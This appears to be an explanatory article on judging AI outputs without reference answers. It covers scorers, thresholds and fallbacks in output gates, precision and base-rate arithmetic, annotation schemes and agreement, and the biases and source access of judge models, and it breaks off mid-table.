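# Judging open-ended AI outputs without a reference answer, and what to do when one is rejected

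## What it means to judge an output without a reference

Quality estimation means automatically judging a machine-written text without a correct answer to compare it with. The name comes from machine translation, but the same problem arises with summaries, advice, chat replies and stories. Because no reference answer is needed, a program can judge a text after the model writes it and before the user reads it. If the program rejects the text, the system can try again, deliver something else or deliver nothing.

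The *output* is the text being judged. A *reference* is an answer that a person has written or approved. The *source* is the material the output must be faithful to, such as the article behind a summary or the sentence behind a translation. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) makes nearly the same distinctions but calls the source the "context".

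### Why comparison works for arithmetic and fails for a summary

The reference answer for 17 × 24 is 408, so a program can check a model's output by comparing two strings. The program may need an extra rule to accept "408.0", but the list of acceptable answers is still short.

Summaries have no such list. Ten competent editors would summarise the same article in ten different ways, and most of the ten would be fine. Zhang, Zecevic and colleagues (2025), in *ARGENT*, put the difficulty into a formula. Let $Y$ be the set of all acceptable outputs for a task (they call it the reference space), $\hat{y}$ the output to judge, and $f$ some function that measures how similar two texts are. The ideal score is then

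$$E = \max_{y \in Y} f(\hat{y}, y),$$

the similarity between the output and whichever acceptable text comes closest to it. For arithmetic, $Y$ has one member and $f$ is a test for equality. For a summary nobody can write out $Y$, so evaluators collect one reference, or a handful, and take the maximum over those. A maximum over part of a set can't exceed the maximum over the whole, so the score they compute is at most $E$ and often far below it. A low score may mean that the summary is bad. It may also mean that the summary is close to a good one that nobody happened to write down.

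*Referenceless Quality Estimation for Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2017) gives examples where human ratings disagreed with BLEU, a standard measure that counts the word sequences an output shares with its reference. In one, a system had to turn a database record into a sentence about a restaurant. The human reference was "la ciccia is a moderate price restaurant in bernal heights", and the system wrote "la ciccia, is in the bernal heights area with a moderate price range." People gave the system's sentence a median of 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, while BLEU gave it 1 on the same scale. BLEU can also score a sentence too high. People gave a hotel sentence containing the phrase "pricey price range" a median of 2, but BLEU gave it 4.5 because nearly all the words matched the reference.

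The overall results agree with those two picked examples. Over 2,460 ratings of restaurant and hotel sentences, BLEU had a correlation of 0.074 with the human ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. ROUGE-L, another word-overlap measure, reached 0.079. Dušek and colleagues trained a small neural network to rate sentences using only the database record and the output, with no reference. It reached 0.273, and 0.330 once they added artificially damaged sentences to its training data. That is clearly better than word overlap but still weak, perhaps partly because the raters agreed with one another only moderately.

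More references would help, but Ito and colleagues note that they are expensive and that collecting enough of them is especially hard for dialogue and stories. A live service has no reference regardless of budget, because the user's article has just arrived and no person has summarised it.

### Tasks with a source and tasks with almost none

Without a reference, the next best thing to check an output against is its source. How well this works depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from those where the output has to reflect an input faithfully, such as translation and summarisation, to those where the model invents content, such as story writing. Image captioning and expanding a short text into a longer one fall somewhere between.

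Near the faithful end, checking an output against its source can catch many errors without deciding what the ideal wording would be. If a summary gives a company's loss as $3 million and the article gives $30 million, the summary is wrong, however well it reads. A translation that drops a "not" is wrong too. The check works because the source limits what the output may claim, even though it leaves the phrasing open.

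Ito and colleagues point out that even when an output can be compared with its source, the comparison is a poor way to detect wordiness, repetition, incoherence, clumsy language or rudeness. For example, a summary can be unreadable even if every sentence is true to the article.

The source gives a scorer little to check a story against. Given the premise "a lighthouse keeper finds a letter", a program can check for the keeper and the letter, but everything else in the story is supposed to be new. The scorer has to work from the output alone, or from other texts of known quality. *BLEU Neighbors* (2020) finds the sentences most similar to the new one among those people have already rated, and averages their ratings. On dialogue and open-ended text, its estimates were on average closer to the true rating than a single human annotator's were. *ARGENT* damages good texts by a known amount, shuffling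 words or changing their form ("I like books" becomes "I like booked"), and trains a model to predict the damage. Both approaches measure aspects of language quality, but a dull story in perfect English would presumably still score well on *ARGENT*'s measure.

### From speech recognition to generated text

The idea of attaching a separate estimate of correctness to a system's output came from speech recognition. Gandrabur and Foster (2003) applied it to translation in *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*, where they described it as virtually unknown in the rest of language processing. They used it in a tool that suggested the next few words while a translator typed. The translation model already attached a probability to each suggestion, but such probabilities are often unreliable, so they trained a second, smaller model to estimate whether the suggestion was correct. This helped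 most with the weakest of their three translation models. With each method set to keep 80% of the correct suggestions, the translation model's own probability caught 66% of the wrong ones, and the second model, a neural network, caught 77%. The gain was only about one percentage point with the other two translation models, whose own probabilities were better.

In that work, a suggestion counted as correct only if the same words appeared in the reference translation. References therefore supplied the labels for training and testing, but the finished scorer ran without them. Many later reference-free methods also need human ratings or other training data, which is why Ito and colleagues say these methods are by no means free of cost.

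*Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2004) moved on to whole sentences. It ranked translations by an automatic measure and labelled the top 5%, or the top 30%, as correct, but nothing guarantees that exactly 5% or 30% of translations are good. *Estimating the Sentence-Level Quality of Machine Translation Systems* (Specia, Cancedda and colleagues, 2009) predicted a continuous score instead, partly because a clear line between good and bad translations may be hard to find. *Improving the Confidence of Machine Translation Quality Estimates* (Specia, Saunders and colleagues, 2009) went back to separating good translations from bad, because a professional who tries to repair a bad machine translation and then gives up can lose more time than translating from scratch would have taken. Its system predicted a score from 1 to 4 and withheld translations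 that fell below a threshold.

By 2012 the subject had its own competition at the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT). WMT's *Shared Task* (2012) gave participants English sentences with their machine translations into Spanish and asked them to rate how much editing each translation would need, on a scale from 1 to 5. The test data contained no references. Eleven teams took part, according to *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (2012). The work extended beyond translation a few years later. In 2017, Dušek and colleagues built a scorer for restaurant and hotel text, which they believed was the first trainable one for text generated from data. The 2025 survey also covers question answering, dialogue, stories and image captions, and its methods include judge models, which are language models prompted to score outputs.

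### The parts of a gate

A *gate* is a scorer with a threshold and a fallback, placed between the model and the user. It works in a fixed order:

1. The model writes an output.
2. The scorer takes the output, and the source if there is one, and returns a number $s$. The scorer might be a judge model, or a failure classifier trained on examples of known kinds of bad output.
3. The system compares $s$ with the threshold $\theta$. If $s$ measures quality, the gate rejects the output when $s < \theta$. If $s$ is a probability that the output is bad, the direction flips.
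4. If the output passes, the user gets it. If it doesn't, the fallback acts.

The translation tools already had a score, a threshold and a fallback. Gandrabur and Foster's tool estimated the typing time a suggestion would save, used a threshold of zero, and suggested nothing when the estimate fell short. In the 2009 post-editing system, a person translated the sentence from scratch when the output was rejected. Dušek and colleagues also proposed using their scorer at run time, replacing poor outputs with text generated by hand-written rules. A gate runs while somebody waits, so a scorer that is fast enough for an overnight evaluation can be too slow for a gate.

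### Ranking systems and rejecting one output

Much of the research on scorers is about comparing systems, whereas a gate has to accept or reject a single output. To find out whether system A writes better summaries than system B, for example, researchers score a thousand outputs from each and compare the averages.

Averaging over many outputs can cancel much of a scorer's error. Suppose that the error on a single output is typically one point on a six-point scale, and that errors are independent. Over 1,000 outputs, the error of the average is about 0.03 points ($1/\sqrt{1000}$), so the scorer can reliably distinguish two systems that differ by 0.2, even though its score for any single output is still typically off by a point. Good results at ranking systems are therefore weak evidence that a scorer will work well as a gate, which has to accept or reject individual outputs. Some measures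 for open-ended text can't be used as a gate. Mauve, for instance, measures how far a whole collection of generated texts differs from a collection of human ones, and Zhang and colleagues observe that measures of this kind can't assess an individual output.

A scorer that only ranks outputs isn't enough by itself either, because it can pick the better of two summaries when both contain a false claim. Deciding whether to accept an output requires a score that means the same thing for every output.

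Averaging scores reduces noise but doesn't remove bias. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) show that a reference-free measure is equivalent to using one generation model to evaluate another, and they argue against using such measures to track progress in translation or summarisation. If the scorer favours texts like those its own underlying model would write, a system that resembles that model scores higher than it should. A gate usually handles the outputs of a single model, so if the bias raises every score equally, the operator can correct for it by raising the threshold. But a scorer with the same blind spots as the model that wrote the output will still pass the errors that model tends to make.

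### A service with 10,000 summaries a day

The arithmetic of a gate is easiest to see with fixed numbers. Imagine a service that writes 10,000 article summaries a day. In 400 of them there is a claim that the article does not support, and those count as bad. The other 9,600 count as good, however plain their prose. The service installs a gate whose scorer catches 85% of the bad summaries and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. (The numbers are invented, and nothing about them is typical of any particular scorer.) A day's output then falls into four groups:

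| | Rejected | Let through | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Good | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 820 | 9,180 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all outputs that are bad before the gate rejects any, here 400 of 10,000, or 4%. *Recall* is the share of bad outputs that the gate rejects, 340 of 400, or 85%. The gate lets through the other 60 bad summaries, which are *misses*, and rejects 480 good ones, which are *false rejections*. *Coverage* is the share of outputs that the gate lets through, 91.8%. *Precision* is the share of rejected outputs that are bad, 340 of 820, or 41%.

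The user is better off. Of the 9,180 summaries delivered, 60 are bad, which is 0.65% against 4% without the gate. But more than half of what the gate rejects was fine, and this surprises people who have just heard "85%" and "5%". The reason is that good summaries outnumber bad ones by 24 to 1, so a small fraction of the good ones is a bigger pile than a large fraction of the bad ones. With base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false rejection rate $f$ (the share of good outputs that the gate rejects),

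$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}.$$

Even with the same scorer, precision changes with $b$. It would be 81% if 20% of the summaries were bad, but about 6% if 0.4% were, which means roughly fifteen good summaries rejected for every bad one. Precision therefore depends on both the scorer and the stream of outputs, so a figure measured on a test set where half the outputs are bad is a poor guide to precision in a service where 4% are.

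Published figures need one more check, because some authors measure performance on accepted outputs instead of rejected ones. The precision and recall reported for the 2009 post-editing system are for the good translations it kept. By that convention, the gate in the table has a precision of 99.3% (9,120 of 9,180) and a recall of 95%. Gandrabur and Foster report a "correct acceptance rate", which is one minus the false rejection rate, and a "correct rejection rate", which is recall as defined here.

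The service has only the bottom row of the table, 820 rejections and 9,180 deliveries. To estimate the other cells, somebody has to compare a sample of summaries from both columns with their articles and decide which ones are bad.

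## Defining a bad output and collecting labelled examples

Two careful people could check the same 100 summaries from the service, and one might find 4 bad ones while the other finds 12. The definition used so far, a claim that the article does not support, leaves open whether to count a rounded figure, a piece of common knowledge that the article never states, or an omitted "probably". Someone has to settle these cases before anyone labels thousands of examples, because a classifier trained on the labels will reproduce the labellers' choices.

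### Sorting failures into categories

A practical way to begin is to read a couple of hundred real outputs and note in plain words what is wrong with each bad one. Sorting the notes then gives the categories. For the summary service, the result might look like this (the examples are invented):

| Failure | Counts as bad | Doesn't count | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong figure or name | "$3 million" where the article has $30 million | "about $30 million" for $29.6 million | High |
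| Lost qualification | "cures migraine" where the article has "may relieve migraine" | "might ease migraine" | High |
| Added fact | A founding date that the article doesn't give, even if correct | "Paris, the capital of France" | Medium |

The column of things that don't count is the most useful because it helps labellers decide borderline cases. Anyone would mark $3 million as wrong, but labellers need a written rule for $29.6 million. When they meet a new borderline case, they add it to the table with a ruling. The operator uses the harm column to decide which failures to collect the most examples of. Harm depends on how the output is used. For example, a lost "may" does more damage in medical news than in film reviews.

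Too many categories make the labels worse. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) criticises a widely used list of translation errors that has 36 subcategories in its core version and about 200 in its full version. The list has separate entries for "Date format" and "Date/time", so annotators have to choose arbitrarily, yet it has none for saying the same thing twice, a common fault in Russian. The paper replaces it with four categories for errors of meaning, six for errors of form, and "Other". A similar split between meaning and form would suit the summary service, which counts only errors of meaning as bad.

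Whether something is an error also depends on which quality the labeller is judging. *OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) presents a scorer that marks errors in summaries, dialogue and stories, one quality at a time. When judging conciseness, it marks the opening words "According to the summary provided" as an error, though they would be harmless if it were judging whether the answer is true.

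### Having a language model do the sorting

Reading and sorting take time, and in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) tried using a language model for both. The model gets the user's input, the correct answer and the faulty output, and describes the most important problem. It then goes through its descriptions one by one and either counts each under an existing failure type or creates a new type with a name and a definition.

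The researchers compared the models' descriptions with their own notes on 297 failed outputs from 12 datasets. The best models, including GPT-4o, identified the same problem as the notes in 65% to 69% of cases, compared with 31% for the smallest model. These figures are approximate because another language model judged whether two descriptions matched, and similar models agreed with a person in only 85% to 90% of 50 test cases.

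The summary service would be harder for a model than the experiment was. In the experiment, the model saw a correct answer, an automatic measure had already picked out the failures, and the annotators skipped outputs with several problems. Without references, the model would have to notice that an output is bad before explaining why, which the experiment didn't measure. The models tested are old by now, and newer ones would probably do better. For now, it seems safer to have people find the bad outputs and write the notes, and to use a model to propose groupings that people then check.

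### Two schemes from translation

Translation researchers have worked out in detail how to turn marked errors into a score. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator highlights every error and gives it a category and a severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set the weights that WMT later adopted. A major error is a real mistake in translation or grammar, and a minor one is a smaller imperfection. The penalty for a segment, usually a sentence or a paragraph, is

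$$\text{penalty} = 5 \times \text{major errors} + 1 \times \text{minor errors}.$$

There are two exceptions. A minor punctuation error costs 0.1, and a segment too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors costs 25. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so 25 is also the maximum. (Some users write the penalties as negative scores.)

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and kept 5 because it best combined stable rankings with the ability to tell translation systems apart. Because they chose it for comparing systems, it may not suit deciding whether to reject a single text. They also dropped the "critical" severity found in other versions of MQM, because its definition depends on context and would be subjective for translation in general. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes a version used by the company Unbabel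 that keeps "critical", with a weight of 10. Subjectivity is less of a problem for a service that knows its own context, such as a medical news service, which could define "critical" as a wrong dose.

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name, ESA, that drops error categories. The annotator marks major and minor errors, then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100, where 0 means no meaning is preserved, 33 some, 66 most, and 100 a perfect translation. A tutorial teaches the scale with a German sentence meaning "The dog ran outside". The translation "The dog walked outside" has one minor error and should get 80, while "The dog stayed inside" has a major error and should get 20.

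Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, give a short text that is useful for comparing the two schemes. The Italian source means "We don't speak Italian." The translation is "I don't speak Spanish!" An MQM annotator could reason as follows:

- "Spanish" for "Italian" reverses the point of the sentence, so it is a major error and costs 5.
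- The exclamation mark is a minor punctuation error and costs 0.1.
- "I" for "we" costs 5 if the annotator thinks it matters who is speaking, and 1 if not.

The penalty is therefore 10.1 or 6.1, depending on how the annotator judges one pronoun. An ESA annotator would mark the same words and then rate the whole sentence. Lavie and colleagues give it 25%.

Kocmi and colleagues point out that MQM's penalty grows with length. A text with two major errors gets a penalty of 10, and the same text repeated gets 20, though its quality hasn't changed. A long summary with five clumsy phrases would get the same penalty as one with a single false figure. A more useful label for a gate is whether the output contains at least one major error of the kinds in the table of failures.

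With ESA, someone still has to decide which scores count as bad. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a variant in which annotators score several translations of the same text together, defines score ranges by how much editing a text needs. A text scoring 65 to 80 needs light proofreading, and one scoring 45 to 60 is usable only after substantial revision. No one revises the service's summaries before users get them, so a cut-off between 60 and 65 would be a sensible first guess.

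### How far annotators agree

Kocmi and colleagues had two groups score the same segments with ESA, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.48. With MQM the correlation was 0.28, but those groups used different software, so the comparison isn't quite fair. When annotators repeated their ESA work two months later, their new scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with their earlier ones. When one ESA group had marked a major error in a segment, the other group marked that segment too about 85% of the time, against 68% for minor errors, which is another reason to define "bad" by major errors.

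The choice of annotators can matter more than the choice of scheme. Popov and colleagues repeated part of WMT's 2024 ESA annotation, for English to Russian, with better-qualified people and some extra examples in the guidelines. The original annotators had spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and marked 0.65 errors on average. The new ones spent about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34. The new scores also separated eight sets of translations into six statistically distinct groups, up from two, which careless over-marking wouldn't do. The summary service's base rate of 4% therefore depends partly on who did the labelling, and slower readers might well find a higher rate.

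When bad outputs are rare, the share of labels on which two people agree looks better than it should. Suppose Ana and Ben each label the same 100 summaries:

| | Ben: bad | Ben: good | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana: bad | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Ana: good | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

They agree on 92 of 100. But two people who each called 8% of summaries bad at random would agree on about 85, nearly all of them summaries that both called good. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

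$$p_e = 0.08 \times 0.08 + 0.92 \times 0.92 \approx 0.853, \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.853}{1 - 0.853} \approx 0.46.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Ana and Ben are about halfway, which makes sense because they agreed on only 4 of the 12 summaries that either of them called bad. If they had agreed on 46 bad summaries and 46 good ones, and each had called 4 of the other 8 bad while the other called them good, they would still agree on 92, but kappa would be 0.84. So it makes little sense to compare kappas from samples with very different shares of bad outputs.

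To find the cause of a low kappa, Ana and Ben should go through the eight summaries they disagreed on. If most involve the same kind of borderline case, the definition needs another rule. To detect inattention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA annotators gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases but marked the damage in only 56%, so a missing mark is weak evidence that a passage is fine. The WMT25 organisers instead had all annotators label the same set of ordinary translations, which Lavie and colleagues describe as a better check of reliability.

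### When a question has no single answer

Some disagreements remain even when the definition is clear and the labellers are careful. Suppose an article reports that a minister "acknowledged" delays, and a summary uses "admitted" instead. A sensible person could say that the article supports the summary or that it doesn't, and could even think both answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy and trace it to missing context or a vague definition of the property being rated.

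Most labelling tasks force a choice between "good" and "bad", which discards information. Suppose ten people label the minister summary, six as good and four as bad. Each may be sure of their label, or all ten may find both labels defensible and have picked one more or less at random. An operator who wants to reject anything that could reasonably count as bad would have the support of four labellers in the first case and all ten in the second, but the votes are the same in both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people choose, no analysis of forced choices can distinguish the two cases unless labellers are told what to do when both labels seem reasonable.

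Guerdan and colleagues tested 9 commercial judge models on 11 rating tasks. They found that choosing a judge by its agreement with forced choices could lead to performance up to 31% worse than choosing one by their method. This figure rests partly on simulation because the human data contained only forced choices. They had to assume how often a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other, and they varied that assumption.

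The simplest remedy they propose is to add a "Maybe" option, which labellers are told to use whenever both answers are reasonable. Alternatively, labellers can select every label that could apply. If an operator already has a large set of forced choices, collecting both kinds of answer for about 100 items recovers much of the lost information. These methods apply to separate labels, not to a continuous scale such as ESA's. The summary service could label each output "good", "bad" or "arguable", and the operator could then decide how to treat the arguable ones. A service for doctors might count them as bad, while one for football fans might accept them.

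### Choosing which outputs to label

At a base rate of 4%, finding 200 bad summaries requires labelling about 5,000 random ones. At three minutes each, that takes 250 hours, and a failure that makes up a tenth of the bad summaries would appear only about 20 times. Targeted sampling is much faster. In the running example, 41% of the summaries the gate rejects are bad, so once the gate is in place, labelling about 480 rejected summaries would give 200 bad ones in roughly 24 hours. Before there is a gate, developers can choose which summaries to label using cruder signals, such as a number in the summary that doesn't appear in the article, or a reader's complaint. Developers can also damage good summaries on purpose to get more bad examples.

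WMT25 also targeted its annotation. Lavie and colleagues describe how the organisers used a program to pick source texts that would be hard to translate, then had people annotate only the half of the inputs whose translations differed most. This is sensible for comparing systems, since there is little point in paying people to compare near-identical translations. But error rates on such texts are a poor guide to error rates on ordinary ones.

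The same problem rules out a targeted sample for validating the summary gate. In a sample from the rejected pile, 41% of summaries are bad instead of 4%, so the estimated base rate would be ten times too high. Recall would also look perfect, because the sample includes only bad summaries that the gate caught and none of the 60 it misses each day. The operator should therefore set aside a random sample before doing any targeting and keep it out of the training data, so that the classifier isn't tested on examples it was trained on. Summaries of the same article should all go in either the training data or the validation sample.

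A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 40 bad summaries. The operator can find more per label by sampling rejections and deliveries at different known rates, then scaling up the counts. Suppose people label 200 of a day's 820 rejections and 1,000 of its 9,180 deliveries. They should find about 83 bad summaries among the rejections, and 83 × 820/200 gives the 340 that the gate caught. Among the deliveries they should find six or seven, which scales up by about nine to roughly 60 misses. That estimate is uncertain, since finding two more or two fewer would change it by 18.

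## Scoring outputs without training data

An operator can start scoring outputs long before there are enough labelled examples to train a classifier, either by prompting a language model to judge each output or by looking for signs that the generating model had high uncertainty about its output. Both methods still need a labelled random sample to validate the scores.

### Four ways to prompt a judge model

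The simplest prompt contains the article, the summary and a request for a score from 1 to 5. A gate can compare the score with a threshold, but such scores are often unstable and skewed high. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on responses to 5,000 prompts, without references. Scores for the same response changed from run to run, and scores bunched near the top of the scale because most responses look strong in isolation. If nearly every summary gets a 4 or a 5, the operator has few thresholds to choose from.

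With a pairwise prompt, the judge picks the better of two outputs. This suits a system that generates several candidates and keeps the best one, but the judge can't reject both outputs.

A rubric replaces the overall score with yes-or-no criteria. The summary service's table of failures translates into criteria almost line by line:

- Does every figure and name in the summary match the article?
- Does the summary keep qualifications such as "may" and "up to"?
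- Does the article support every other claim?

The gate can reject a summary that fails any of these criteria, and a person reviewing the rejection can see which one failed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) adds that yes-or-no criteria avoid two problems with other methods. Pairwise judgments can depend on the order in which the outputs appear, and the scale used for single scores can drift.

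The evidence for asking a judge to explain each verdict is weak. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judge models with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses. Asking for explanations didn't consistently improve agreement with people. Judges could also produce explanations that supported their own verdicts when people disagreed with them, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a rejection was right. When the prompt did ask for explanations, judging each criterion in a separate call lowered agreement for all 12 judges. Bavaresco (2025) also found that prompting judges to reason step by step didn't reliably help.

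Writing good criteria takes some knowledge of what users care about. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose criteria, then used fewer than 100 human ratings to choose and weight them. On product descriptions, the weighted criteria had a rank correlation of 0.38 with human ratings, compared with 0.27 for the same model prompted with only the instructions given to the human raters.

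The fourth kind of prompt, now mostly of historical interest, comes from G-Eval, a method published in 2023. It makes single scores finer by using the probability that the judge model assigns to each possible score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p(k).$$

Suppose a judge gives one summary a 0.6 probability of scoring 4 and a 0.4 probability of scoring 5, and gives another 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 3. The most likely score for both is 4, but the probability-weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6, so a threshold of 4 would separate them. When a model's probabilities weren't available, G-Eval estimated them from 20 sampled scores, which made it expensive.

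Finer scores weren't necessarily more accurate. When Kartáč and colleagues compared scorers that rate the factual consistency of news summaries, G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average rank correlation of 0.61 with human ratings, and GPT-4 with a direct prompt had 0.64. Their own scorer, which averages the ratings of five open models, had 0.69.

### How far judges agree with people

Judges often err towards acceptance. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, an undated article from the National University of Singapore, reports that judge models accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught under 25% of incorrect ones. In the summary service, a judge that accepted exactly 96% of good summaries and caught exactly 25% of bad ones would be right about 93% of the time, whereas a program that accepted everything would be right about 96% of the time. The judge would miss 300 of the 400 bad summaries each day.

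Newer judges do much better on some tasks. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. On JudgeBench, where the labels are based on objective correctness, Cohen's kappa was 0.31 for GPT-4o (2024) and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chat replies, they scored 0.45 and 0.49. A judge that agreed with people on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons had a kappa of only about 0.48, perhaps partly because the percentage leaves out pairs that people called ties.

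The best judges' low scores on preferences may reflect disagreement among people as much as the judges' limits. Still, success on questions with checkable answers doesn't show that a judge can rate advice or stories. Mikhailov and colleagues found a similar result when judges could choose either response or a tie. The best judge matched the human choice 69% of the time, while always answering "tie" would have matched 48%.

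The ranking of judges also changes with the task. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) found, in a test covering 27 languages, that the choice of judge explained about seven times as much of the variation in scores as the prompting strategy did. Operators should therefore compare candidate judges on the outputs they need to score before spending much time on the prompt.

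### Position, length and self-preference

A judge with position bias favours an output because of where it appears in a pairwise prompt. Norman and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins differed from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, which means Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time. Among models released in 2026, the difference was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4.

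Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both gave very stable verdicts across repeated tests, yet both had large position biases. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie. A gate that scores one output at a time avoids the problem, but it returns if the system compares several retries.

The evidence on whether judges favour longer responses is less settled. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges), though they used only one rubric. Mikhailov and colleagues found that 10 of 12 judges favoured the longer response more often than people did. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five models tested favoured longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones.

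The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Longer answers are sometimes better, so a judge should sometimes prefer them. Comparing the judge's preferences with people's therefore tests for length bias more directly than measuring how those preferences correlate with length. The summary service can test its gate by checking whether it rejects good short summaries more often than good long ones.

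Self-preference matters most to a gate, because an operator may use the same model to write and to judge. Pombal and colleagues measured it on criteria that a program could check, so there was no dispute about which outputs had failed. Their measure is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that a judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}},$$

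where 1 means no self-preference. On coding problems, most judges had a ratio clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge there, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio may be so high partly because it rarely passed other models' failures. On a test of following instructions, 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two.

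Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference with pairwise prompts than with rubrics or single scores. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every medical judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

Using a judge from another model family is a sensible precaution. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote among judges from several families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. But panels don't reliably improve accuracy, because judges share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one scorer made on criteria for medical conversations. Three language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. The median verdict of the three never beat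 the most accurate single judge in that paper's comparisons. AICET proposes letting a minority of judges veto an output, which should catch more bad outputs but will also reject more good ones.

### What the judge can see

A judge can't check a summary against an article that isn't in its prompt. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a preprint from the company Hosho, measured how much this matters. They kept the judge model and the instructions the same and changed only whether the prompt included the material the output had to respect.

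In one of their examples, an AI was asked about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house and answered that the retrieved passages didn't give enough information to determine it. The answer looked sensibly cautious on its own, and a judge that saw it without the passages found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When the prompt also contained the passages, the judge flagged the answer because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

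The clearest measurement comes from Kumar and colleagues, who tested three judges on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection in which people have labelled whether a document supports each claim. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of bad items the judge flags and the share of good items it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5, and the summary service's hypothetical gate would score 0.90, the average of 85% and 95%. The three judges scored 0.565–0.587 without the document and 0.775–0.795 with it.

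Using a more expensive judge didn't make up for the missing document. Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but without the document the three judges' scores differed by at most 0.022. In a separate test on retrieved passages, scored by the dataset's own rules, Opus 4.8 did worse without the source than a mid-priced judge did with it.

Giving the judge the document reduced false alarms more reliably than it helped the judge find errors. On LLM-AggreFact, the share of supported claims that the judge wrongly flagged fell from 43% to 15%. At 15%, the summary service would still reject 1,440 good summaries a day, even if each summary contained only one claim. On news summaries, the judge without the article flagged 93% of the sentences with errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged slightly fewer of the sentences with errors and only 31%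 of the correct ones.

In tests by Kumar and colleagues, the source also helped the judge find more errors under one method of matching the errors it reported to those people had marked, but not under another. When a small language model did the matching on answers from retrieved passages, the share of errors found rose from 65% to 91%. When any overlap with the text the judge quoted counted as a match, there was no gain. The results that need no matching, such as those on LLM-AggreFact, are therefore stronger evidence.

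The source didn't help everywhere. It barely changed the results on long documents, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.689 to 0.700, and it reduced the share of errors found by 7 to 11 points on translations out of English. Kumar and colleagues also found that how they presented the source mattered:

| Change to the prompt | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Another item's source instead of the right one | False alarms rose from 12.4 per error-free answer, the rate with no source, to 20.9 |
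| Only the source sentences nearest each claim, 11% of the text | The judge found 98% as many errors, with slightly more false alarms |
| Numbered source sentences, with a citation for each complaint | False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer |
| A request to restate the source before judging | Accuracy on long documents fell from 0.700 to 0.665 |

The counts in different rows come from different sets of answers, so they can't be compared. A service could use the citation requirement straight away, since it reduced the share of errors found by only half a percentage point.

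A judge with access to the source can be smaller than a large language model. Kumar and colleagues also used a small entailment model, a program that estimates whether one statement follows from another, to link each claim to evidence in the source. On answers from retrieved passages and structured data, it found about as many errors as the large language model, with a quarter fewer false alarms. But on a set of summaries it flagged 92% of the correct ones because it treated paraphrases as unsupported, so it would be useless for the summary service without further training.

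### When a reference helps

If an operator does have a good summary written by a person, adding it to the judge's prompt seems harmless. In the news-summary test by Kumar and colleagues, it undid most of the benefit of the article:

| In the prompt with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
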